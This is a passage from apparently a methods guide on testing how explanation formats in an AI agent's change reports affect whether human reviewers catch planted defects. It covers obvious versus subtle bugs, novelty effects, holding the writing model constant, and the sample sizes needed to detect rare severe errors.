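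**Defects that are too obvious** can't show which explanation format works better, because reviewers catch them with either one. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught textbook bugs every time, but their detection rate for bugs that broke a business rule ranged from 0% to 100%. In a study by Braz and colleagues, 52 of 80 people found a textbook security flaw, while 14 of another 66 found a less familiar one. Teams can run a pilot to find defects that some reviewers catch and others miss.

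Reviewers may also miss some defects with any format that only directs their attention. Braz and colleagues told the 80 people who had missed the flaw in their study that the code contained a vulnerability, and only 20 then found it.

Novelty can make a new format look better than it is, because reviewers may read an unfamiliar "against" line carefully for a week and then start skipping it. The ten-week plan lets the team check for this by comparing the first few weeks with the last few. Each sitting should also be short, because Kaufman and Murali found in a pilot that participants began to lose attention after ten items.

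The same model should write both versions from the same session record. If a stronger model writes one format and the agent's usual model writes the other, the team can't tell whether the format or the model made the difference. The stronger model might even flag the planted defect, which the usual model wouldn't do. The team should also repeat at least part of the test after a model upgrade.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to test. If only one of the 20 flawed changes would destroy customer data, reviewers will see it about five times in each format. A new format could raise the overall catch rate while making that defect easier to miss. The team can add more defects of this severity and report their results separately, but even if reviewers caught 30 out of 30, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%. Random audits can also miss rare errors. If one report in 1,000 conceals a disaster,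 an audit of 435 reports has about a 35% chance of including one. The team should check every report on changes that could do this much damage, not just a sample.
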